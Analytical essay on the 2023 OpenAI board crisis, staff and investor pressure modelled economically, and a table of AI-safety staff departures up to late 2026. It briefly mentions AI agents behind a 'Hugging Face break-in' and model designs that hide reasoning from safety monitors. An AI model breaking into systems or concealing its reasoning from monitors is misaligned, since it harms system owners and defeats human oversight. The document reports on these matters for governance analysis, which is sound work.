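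One exchange suggests that at least one director would have accepted very large losses. After the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, even more directly than this, that it would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's remark is the best evidence in this case that someone with formal authority was willing to halt AI systems. However, it comes from a colleague who disagreed with her on the point, and accepting a company's collapse during a dispute is different from deciding to stop a dangerous model.

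The timing fits the third part of the claim better. OpenAI's valuation was about $80 billion in October 2023 and still rising, and its customers had not left, so a loss of market share was not the reason the directors lost their seats.

### From 17 to 22 November

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call at about noon Pacific time that they were removing him. He was in Las Vegas for the Formula 1 Grand Prix and had between five and ten minutes' notice. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, also had very little notice. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. The researchers Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor also resigned. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. McCauley and other directors heard reports that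 Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

By Saturday, Altman was at home in San Francisco planning his return with advisers, including Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the political consultant Chris Lehane. Microsoft and several of OpenAI's investors wanted him back. The board agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let the deadline pass.

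That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, Sutskever testified. He didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board, where Anthropic expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately. Reports at the time said only that Dario Amodei had refused to negotiate.

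In the deposition, Eddy implied that Toner had favoured Anthropic, a competitor. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. But a safety-minded director might have preferred Anthropic's leaders for the same reason they left OpenAI, and Eddy's questions don't help to distinguish the two motives. A merger would have reduced competition between frontier developers, and none of the directors proposed using it to stop anything.

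On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati had helped build the case against Altman but was now trying to rehire him, and she kept in close touch with Nadella. She later said the board's handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos". According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian account of her testimony, she feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or xAI and tried to hold them together by rallying them around OpenAI's biggest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce.

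The board responded by replacing Murati with Shear, after two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down. Murati still defends what she did, saying in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks, also includes Toner's less flattering description of Murati as waiting to see which way the wind blew, without realising that she was the wind.

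On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research team. Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry would go with him, and Nadella offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Accounts give the number of signatures as 738 or 745 out of about 770 employees, which is 96% or 97%. The counts most likely differ because people kept signing after the letter first appeared.

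Sutskever was one of the signatories, and he also publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He testified that he hadn't expected the staff to cheer when Altman went, but he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way". He said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Employees, investors and Microsoft had all pressed for his return, and people disagree about whose pressure was decisive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

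### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers made up the special committee that hired WilmerHale and oversaw the investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the investigation's conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board along with three new directors.

That finding doesn't mean the directors were wrong on the facts, because a board can be entitled to dismiss someone whose conduct doesn't oblige it to. The lawyers published no report, which *The New Yorker* said had surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, though somebody involved disputed this. The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, but when Eddy asked him whether he doubted the integrity of their work, he said he had been too far removed from it to judge. The 2026 verdict depended on the date of Musk's lawsuit, so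 it didn't address whether the directors were right.

### What became of the people involved

| Person | Part in the crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed, then reinstated | Rejoined the board in March 2024; still chief executive in November 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | Lost the chair, resigned in protest | Returned; president at the time of the 2026 trial |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for removal, then signed the staff letter | Left the board in November 2023 and the company in May 2024; founded Safe Superintelligence |
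| Helen Toner | Voted for removal | Left the board in November 2023 and continued to work on AI policy |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for removal | Left the board in November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for removal | Kept his seat under the settlement |
| Mira Murati | Supplied evidence, then worked for Altman's return | Resumed her old post; left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab |
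| Emmett Shear | Interim chief executive for three days | Left when Altman returned; later co-founded Softmax, an AI start-up |
| Jakub Pachocki | Resigned in protest | Returned; succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist |
| Aleksander Mądry | Resigned in protest | Returned and led the Preparedness team until July 2024 |

People who sided with Altman mostly did better. Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist six months after the crisis, which is the sharpest contrast. But D'Angelo, who was probably the director who asked Sutskever for the screenshots, kept his seat. Murati, who had done as much as anyone to bring Altman back, left within a year. Two senior research leaders announced their departures on the same day she did (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI*).

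It is also unclear whether those who left were more willing to halt AI systems than those who stayed. Sutskever said he resigned because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati has described her complaints about Altman as being about management, and her start-up has reached a valuation of $12 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Both now have more formal authority than they had at OpenAI, though over smaller companies. Pachocki, who resigned in support of Altman, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits.

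There is better evidence of a change on the board itself. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. A director who knows less about the risks will find it harder to argue with a chief executive who says a model is ready, though safety experience isn't the same as willingness to halt a system.

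Sutskever told the lawyers that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that someone people would describe as a saint would find it very hard to reach that position. He was talking about political skill, which a chief executive would also need to halt an AI system against the wishes of staff and investors.

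## Why the OpenAI board's decision was reversed

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. They reversed it themselves within five days, under pressure from people who had no vote on it. A board that ordered a halt to an AI system might face some of the same pressures, so it matters which ones led the directors to change their decision.

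### The right to decide and control of what staff need

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in a 1997 paper. In their model, a superior has the formal right to choose a project, and both the superior and a subordinate try to learn which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior doesn't know which project is best, they will usually approve what an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are similar enough, because the alternative is to guess. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

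Suppose part-time directors learn enough to judge 10% of decisions and the chief executive, independently, learns enough to judge 90%. The board then makes its own choice 10% of the time and approves the chief executive's choice 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

This resembles what OpenAI's directors said about their position before the crisis, when they depended on Altman for most of what they knew. But it doesn't explain the reversal, because in Aghion and Tirole's model an informed superior can impose their own choice. By November 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had given the independent directors plenty of information, some of it second-hand, and the board had made its own choice.

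In Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1990 paper on property rights and the firm, an owner's power over employees comes from being able to stop them from using the company's assets, since the owner can't own the employees themselves. Employees give way to the owner when their work would be worth little without those assets. If they could do the same work with another company's assets, the owner has little to threaten them with.

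Suppose OpenAI's assets and staff are worth 100 together, the assets are worth 10 without the staff, and the staff could produce 10 elsewhere. The two sides gain 80 by agreeing, and if they split that gain equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose the legal rights stay the same, but another company can offer equally good equipment, so the staff could produce 80 elsewhere. The two sides then gain only 10 by agreeing, and splitting it equally leaves 15 for whoever controls the assets and 85 for the staff.

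OpenAI's researchers needed computing power most, and much of it belonged to Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI with a mixture of cash and computing credits. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's technology. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, recounts that some of Dario Amodei's team thought the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access than Altman had described to them. If the board had locked its staff out of OpenAI, they could probably have carried on much of their work at Microsoft.

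Hart and Moore's theory is about bargaining over money, though, and a charity's directors don't have to care how much the company is worth. Directors willing to lose the company could have refused every demand. Helen Toner apparently came close to that position, but Sutskever signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. The staff's threat worked partly because some directors wanted OpenAI to survive.

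### A model of the staff letter

The letter threatened to take nearly everyone to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Each signature carried a risk, because a board that held out would leave the signers having to leave or back down. A simple model can show how that risk depends on other people's signatures. An employee signs if:

(1 − x)C ≤ V/N + a

- x is the share of staff the employee expects to sign. For simplicity, it is also the chance that the board gives way.
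- C is the cost to the employee of carrying out the threat, such as lost pay and forfeited shares.
- V is what the employee's shares would lose if the board held out.
- N is the number of employees, here 770. One more signature raises the chance that the board gives way by 1/N, so V/N is what the employee's own signature is worth in protecting the shares.
- a is what signing is worth for any other reason, including loyalty, solidarity with colleagues and fear of being left out.

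The left side is the expected cost of signing, and the right side is the highest cost an employee would accept. Suppose V is $770,000 for everyone, so V/N is $1,000, and staff fall into four groups. All these numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of staff | Highest expected cost they accept, including the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 20% | $150,000 |
| Willing | 50% | $20,000 |
| Hesitant | 26% | $3,000 |
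| Opposed | 4% | Will not sign |

Suppose C is $100,000 without a job offer. Someone who expects no other signatures faces the full amount, so only the loyal sign. Their signatures reduce the expected cost for everyone else to $80,000, four times what the willing accept, so signatures stop at 20%. Even if everyone expected 96% to sign, which would lower the cost to $4,000, the hesitant wouldn't sign. That would raise the cost to $30,000, and the willing wouldn't sign either.

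Now a rival guarantees everyone a job, and C falls to $5,000. The loyal and the willing sign immediately, bringing the letter to 70%. The expected cost of signing falls to $1,500, so the hesitant sign too, which brings the letter to 96% and lowers each signer's expected cost to $200.

The letter in the example reaches 96% because the example assumes that 4% of the staff are opposed, so its match with the real letter, which also reached about 96%, is not evidence for the model. The result also depends on the willing group's limit. If that limit were $30,000, a letter signed by 70% of the staff could sustain itself without any job offer, once people expected it to.

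Removing the shares from the model changes little. If V is zero, everyone's limit drops by $1,000, and the letter with a job guarantee still reaches 96%. If shares are the only motive (a is zero), nobody will sign first, because the $5,000 risk is more than the $1,000 that the shares add to their limit. Everyone signs only if they expect at least 80% of their colleagues to sign. Employees who care only about money would like the letter to succeed but would rather somebody else started it. This is a weakness of the model if staff can talk and agree to sign together, as OpenAI's could, because they would then compare the risk with their combined stake, which is $593 million in the example.

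### The tender offer

The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion when the board dismissed Altman. The crisis put that sale at risk, along with a possible second sale for early investors. Thrive's offer went ahead after Altman returned.

Staff with shares to sell had a reason to want Altman back. Carrying out their threat to leave would have hurt them, because OpenAI's shares would have been worth very little without its staff, so the letter was useful to them only if the board gave in.

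The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether money was the motive. At the lower count of 738, only 32 people didn't sign. If a fifth of the staff (154 people) had no shares worth selling, at least 122 of them must have signed anyway. So either other motives were enough for most of them, or they followed colleagues who had more to lose. A letter signed by half the staff would have been better evidence, because researchers could have compared the shareholdings of signers and non-signers.

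### Microsoft and the other investors

Investors began pressing for Altman's return at once. Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital all wanted him back. Investors had also prepared a list of replacement directors that reportedly included Bret Taylor, who later became chair. Microsoft also tried to get a board seat.

The order of events helps separate the effect of investor pressure from that of Microsoft's job offer. Despite the pressure, the directors appointed Emmett Shear on Sunday instead of reinstating Altman. They settled only after the job offer and the staff letter. Investor pressure without the letter had not been enough, although two more days of pressure might have been.

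Writing that Monday in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, Meyer (2023) called Microsoft "clearly the power player". Microsoft had influence as OpenAI's investor, its supplier of computing power, a holder of rights to its technology and a possible employer for its staff. If Microsoft could only have refused to invest more, its threat would have taken longer to affect OpenAI.

It is unknown whether Microsoft could have hired more than 700 people on equivalent terms, because almost no one needed to take up its offer. Employees' belief that it could was enough for the letter to gain signatures.

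Competition also contributed to the reversal, because Microsoft's demand for OpenAI's researchers made it less risky for them to threaten to quit. If OpenAI had been the only company able to use their skills, each signer would have risked a long search for a worse job. But Microsoft was also protecting its investment, and it may have been acting more as an alarmed shareholder than as a competitor for staff.

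### Loyalty and fear

In November 2026 Altman told an Indian podcaster that no single thing explained the support and that it wasn't about him in particular. He credited OpenAI with having brought together people who shared a mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). The answer is modest, but it is also convenient for a chief executive whose former colleagues have accused him under oath of lying.

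The best evidence of loyalty comes from the people who acted before signing the employee letter carried little risk. Greg Brockman and three researchers resigned on the day of the dismissal, with no job guaranteed. Dozens more announced their resignations when Shear took over. These people correspond to the loyal group in the model and were probably a small minority. Their resignations don't show whether they were loyal to Altman, to the product plans he stood for or to one another.

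Two of the best-known signatories, Murati and Sutskever, had built the case against Altman, so signing didn't require trust in him. 中国企业家杂志 reports that Murati signed first. Their signatures may also have encouraged others, since staff who saw the board's own allies demand its resignation had good reason to think the board would lose.

Toner attributes other critics' silence to fear. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), a podcast interview, she described a "collective action problem" in which quite a lot of people had bad things to say about a powerful person but kept quiet for as long as they expected that person to keep power. She had said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She thought she could speak more openly than some others because her career didn't depend entirely on Silicon Valley.

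In the model, this kind of fear grows with the number of signatures, because each one makes Altman's return more likely. Suppose staff who refuse to sign would lose $10,000 in career prospects if he came back, and an employee who supports the board would pay $2,000 to keep their name off the letter. If 40% of colleagues are expected to sign, the expected loss from refusing is $4,000 and signing costs $5,000 (the $2,000 plus an expected $3,000 from the threat), so the employee refuses. At 70%, the loss from refusing is $7,000 and signing costs $3,500, so the employee signs a letter they disagree with.

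The direct evidence that employees signed the letter out of fear is weaker than the argument that they did. Toner was a party to the dispute and, as an outside director, didn't work with most of the staff. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports her saying that a company lawyer tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, which would be evidence of pressure on a director but not on employees. Employees could have signed out of fear or enthusiasm, and the signatures don't show which. An anonymous staff ballot that weekend could have.

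### What the board left unsaid and undone

The board gave the staff almost nothing to weigh against all this. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written a few days after the dismissal, described the reason for it as just as confusing as on the first day. The lack of a clear reason made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs", as Fortune (2024) put it after Toner later gave a fuller account.

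The directors shared little, and other people's explanations spread instead. Toner told Clearer Thinking that a story about a frightened board choosing safety over progress took hold within hours and had no connection with reality. She acknowledged that many people were frustrated with the directors for sharing so little, but called the reasons for it long, complicated and not very interesting.

Toner gave the rumour about Q*, the research project that supposedly alarmed the board, as an example of a false story she didn't correct. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview, she said the rumour was "totally false". She said the directors knew about the research but had received no letter about a breakthrough. She had kept quiet, she said, because the work was confidential until OpenAI released the products based on it. Confidentiality can't fully explain the board's silence,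 since telling the staff that several executives had complained about Altman's honesty would have revealed no research.

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. They had been talking for weeks without a leak, so they had time to write a fuller statement and to ask the executives who had complained whether they would stand by it publicly. They also appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the dismissal.

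Secrecy partly explains the reversal. Directors who feared, as Sutskever did, that Altman would quash the discussions could hardly consult Microsoft or the senior staff beforehand. They kept the element of surprise but had no allies lined up when the reaction came.

It is unclear how much a better explanation would have changed. If staff had read Sutskever's memo on the first day, they might have accepted Altman's removal, or they might have noticed, as OpenAI's lawyer later did, how much of it was hearsay. They would still have had their shares and the offer from Microsoft. Toner has also said that staff saw only two options at the time, Altman's return with a new board or the end of OpenAI. A memo about his honesty would not have given them a third unless the board had also shown how the company would survive without him.

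### If a board ordered a halt and explained it well

The main difference from 2023 would be the chief executive's position on the halt. If the chief executive supports it, the staff have nobody obvious to rally around. If the chief executive resists it, the board may have to dismiss them to make the halt take effect, which would put it in a situation close to that of OpenAI's directors.

| Pressure on the board | Chief executive opposes the halt | Chief executive supports the halt |
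|---|---|---|
| Shares | Staff and investors may lose money | The same |
| Jobs at a rival | The chief executive can negotiate a move for everyone | Rivals recruit people one by one |
| Investors | They can support the chief executive against the board | They would have to replace both |
| Loyalty to the chief executive | Helps to end the halt | Helps to keep it in place |
| Fear of the chief executive | Discourages support for the halt | Discourages opposition to it |
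| Poor preparation | Avoidable, but the board may again want secrecy | Avoidable |

The financial pressures would recur in either case, even with an explanation. They may be larger now, since OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was about ten times the valuation in the 2023 tender offer. A rival would find it harder to offer every employee a job, as Microsoft did, because OpenAI has grown and the rival would need nearly six times as many places. But offers to the few hundred researchers who make the models more capable might be enough to end a halt.

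An explanation from the board could still greatly reduce support for the letter. In the model, if it persuades half the people in each group not to sign and a rival still guarantees jobs, only 35% sign at first. The expected cost of signing is then $3,250, slightly more than the hesitant will accept. The total stays at 35%, or reaches 48% if the hesitant expect one another to sign, both far below 96%. If the explanation persuades only a quarter of each group, 72% sign. Removing the job guarantee has a larger effect than either explanation, since without it at most 20% sign, even if the board explains nothing.

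Persuading half the staff is hard, however. Toner told Clearer Thinking that the more people must agree to a decision, the more obvious the case for it has to be, and she applied this to AI as well as to dismissals. A system might be unsafe, but not obviously enough for that many people to support stopping it. A board could also face the confidentiality problem Toner described with Q*, because the best evidence for a halt would often concern an unannounced model. The board could show the evidence to the company's staff, but outsiders, including investors and journalists, would have to take much of it on trust.

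The AI employees' appeal of July 2026 for tools to slow development suggests that staff may be more favourable to halts than they were in 2023. But it doesn't show how the same people would react if their own company stopped alone while a rival was offering them work.

Toner still thinks the dismissal was right. Asked in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she said that of course she would, as Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports from The Verge's *Decoder* podcast. She also said the directors had known it would be painful. That seems inconsistent with Sutskever's testimony that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way, though the two directors may have expected different things.

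She also said the situation is bad if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and a wider range of people involved in the decisions. But OpenAI already had an unusual structure in 2023, and she has said it was "not at all sufficient" under pressure. On Hart and Moore's account, a new structure would do better only if it changed what staff could do elsewhere, for example by giving the board control over computing power that staff couldn't easily replace, or by requiring rival developers to halt too.

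## Departures and dismissals of safety staff, 2020 to 2026

About 30 of OpenAI's 770 employees did not sign the letter that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike appear to have been among them, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. All four worked on AI safety or policy and had left by May 2024. If the other non-signers left as quickly, that would be good evidence that OpenAI shed people who didn't support its chief executive, but it is unknown how many stayed. Not signing didn't always mean siding with the directors, since Leike had called on them to resign.

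The table covers the best-documented departures since 2020 of people who worked on safety or left over safety concerns. The last column matters most, because a departure is relevant to the claim only if the person had the authority to halt an AI system and was willing to use it.

| Person, company and date | Post | How they left, and their reason | Company's account | Next | Power to order or block a halt |
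|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Co-lead of the Ethical AI team | Says Google dismissed her in a dispute over a paper | Said it had accepted her resignation | Founded a research institute | No |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, February 2021 | Co-lead of the Ethical AI team | Dismissed after searching her emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment | Said she had moved confidential files out of the company | Hugging Face | No |
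| Dario Amodei and seven colleagues, OpenAI, December 2020 to early 2021 | Vice-president of research; the others worked on research, policy and safety | Resigned over OpenAI's approach to safety | Said they planned a project with less focus on products | Founded Anthropic | Amodei probably had some, over research |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Vice-president and research scientist | Resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI | Said it was committed to a responsible approach | Independent | No |
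| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Safety researcher | Dismissed; denies sharing anything sensitive | Alleged a leak | Founded an investment firm | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Resigned; no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly | Later dropped the exit terms he had refused | Runs a forecasting nonprofit | No |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist | Resigned to pursue a new vision | Praised him | Founded Safe Superintelligence | A board vote until November 2023 |
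| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-lead of the Superalignment team | Resigned; said products had come before safety | Said it must keep improving its safety work | Anthropic | No |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | Resigned to do research more independently | Supported his decision | Founded an institute for AI auditing | No |
| Lilian Weng, OpenAI, November 2024 | Vice-president of research and safety | Resigned; wanted to try something new | Thanked her | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab | Sat on a safety committee in 2024 |
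| Igor Babuschkin, xAI, summer 2025 | Co-founder | Resigned; wanted to fund safety research | Elon Musk thanked him | Founded an investment firm | Probably some, over engineering |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research | Resigned; gave no specific reason | Said he did not run its wider safeguards | Planned to study poetry | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher | Resigned; warned that AI could wipe out humanity | Its chief executive soon endorsed a slower pace | Left the industry | No known power |
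| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Co-lead of the safety cases programme | Dismissed; disputes the grounds | Mishandling sensitive information | Unknown | None formally |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, October 2026 | Safety researcher | Dismissed; disputes the grounds | The same | Unknown | No |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, October 2026 | Safety researcher | Dismissed; disputes the grounds | The same | Unknown | No |
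| David Robinson, OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Led work on safety reports | Resigned; said OpenAI was not careful enough | Said it holds models back when it needs to | Unknown | Helped to write the rules, with no known veto |

Amodei, Sutskever and Babuschkin had the most authority of anyone in the table, and each later founded his own organisation. Most of the others could only try to persuade someone else to order a halt.

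### Google and the founding of Anthropic

In December 2020 managers at Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the names of Google employees off it. She replied with conditions for staying, and Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned. Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, then used a program to search her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

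Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within three months, while Google's business was growing strongly. Gebru's paper recommended weighing the costs before building ever larger language models, so a commercial motive is plausible. But neither woman had tried to stop a product, and Gebru had recently criticised Google's treatment of women and minority staff in a message to colleagues.

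Hinton left Google weeks after it merged his research division into Google DeepMind. He said Google had acted very responsibly, and he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer, so his departure provides little evidence about selection inside the company.

The group that left OpenAI for Anthropic included Jack Clark, the head of policy, and Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) attributes all the departures to disagreement about OpenAI's approach to safety. That is probably too simple. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions for staying included control of all research, and someone can want that for reasons of safety, ambition or both.

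### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later, both team leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had closed the team.

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when future models would meet the company's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company. Fortune later reported that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised.

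Of the 2024 departures, Leike's best fits the second part of the claim. He kept his title but lost the means to do his work, so he had lost real authority before he resigned. His team was competing for computing power with products that OpenAI was racing to release, and the company's valuation was still rising. But Leike was asking for resources to do research, and neither he nor OpenAI has said that he tried to stop a model.

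Six other people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI between February and May 2024, by Transformer's count. William Saunders and Ryan Lowe resigned. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another Superalignment researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. O'Keefe and Kokotajlo left in April.

Aschenbrenner says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner also describes an earlier conflict. After a serious security incident, he gave the board a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were vulnerable to espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. He says human resources gave him an official warning for it. He also says that before his dismissal, interviewers questioned him about his views on safety and the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.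 This is his own account, and his memo asked for better security, which would not have required halting AI systems.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that publishing research on the risks of AGI had become harder and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was appropriate. His worries about the company's culture began before the crisis of November 2023, but the removal of three safety-minded directors strengthened them.

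That autumn OpenAI also closed the team that advised on its readiness for AGI, as the team's leader, Brundage, left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, resigned soon afterwards, saying that the culture had changed since many important colleagues left and that she could do more for safety outside the company, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This is Hirschman's mechanism, in which each exit makes the next more likely. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left at about the same time and later called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported.

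### Exit terms and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

He then helped the news site Vox expose the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

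These terms gave anyone who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 a financial reason to explain their departure blandly or not at all. Leike published his criticism in the same week that Vox revealed the terms, and many of the most outspoken departures came later. The apparent rise in resignations over safety may therefore be partly a rise in how many people felt free to give that reason.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked companies to make four commitments:

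- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to punish critics by taking their shares;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI came from conduct that was not yet illegal. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Current employees are therefore likely to be missing from public lists of a company's critics.

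The four commitments would have made it less risky to speak up, so a larger share of the people willing to halt AI systems might keep their jobs. None of the commitments would have given the signatories power to stop a model.

### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Sharma warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and said he hoped to become "invisible" (Tech Brew (2026)). The letter is compatible with the claim that AI companies select against people willing to halt AI systems, but he names no decision he opposed, and he was worried about more than AI.

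Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in. He was reacting to what another company's agents had done. His public warning came shortly before Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed "pacing" the development of frontier models, so he may have had more influence in the week he left than during his time there. If so, his departure resembles the noisy exits that Hirschman thought were close to voice.

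Three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced around the turn of 2026 that they were leaving. CNN reported in January that Elon Musk, the chief executive, had recently told staff he was unhappy about restrictions on the company's image generator. We would expect safety staff to leave after such a complaint if xAI selected against people willing to halt AI systems, but the three gave no public reasons. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members into the group that builds generative AI products. Because they kept their jobs, a list of departures would not include this change.

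### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni, which The Free Press Journal dates to 1 October, grew out of an argument about whether people can still follow AI models' reasoning. Reasoning models write out notes, known as a chain of thought, as they work through a problem, and safety researchers read them to find out what a model is planning. During the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

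Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and other OpenAI staff had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times). He also says that he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

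The proposal is the closest any of the three is known to have come to supporting a halt. OpenAI would have had to give up a line of development that might have made its models more capable. But the agreement would also have bound its rivals, so supporting it doesn't show that Balesni wanted OpenAI to stop alone.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began an investigation into the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the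 same time.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him he had contacted a third party through unapproved channels. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking (The Indian Express). Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

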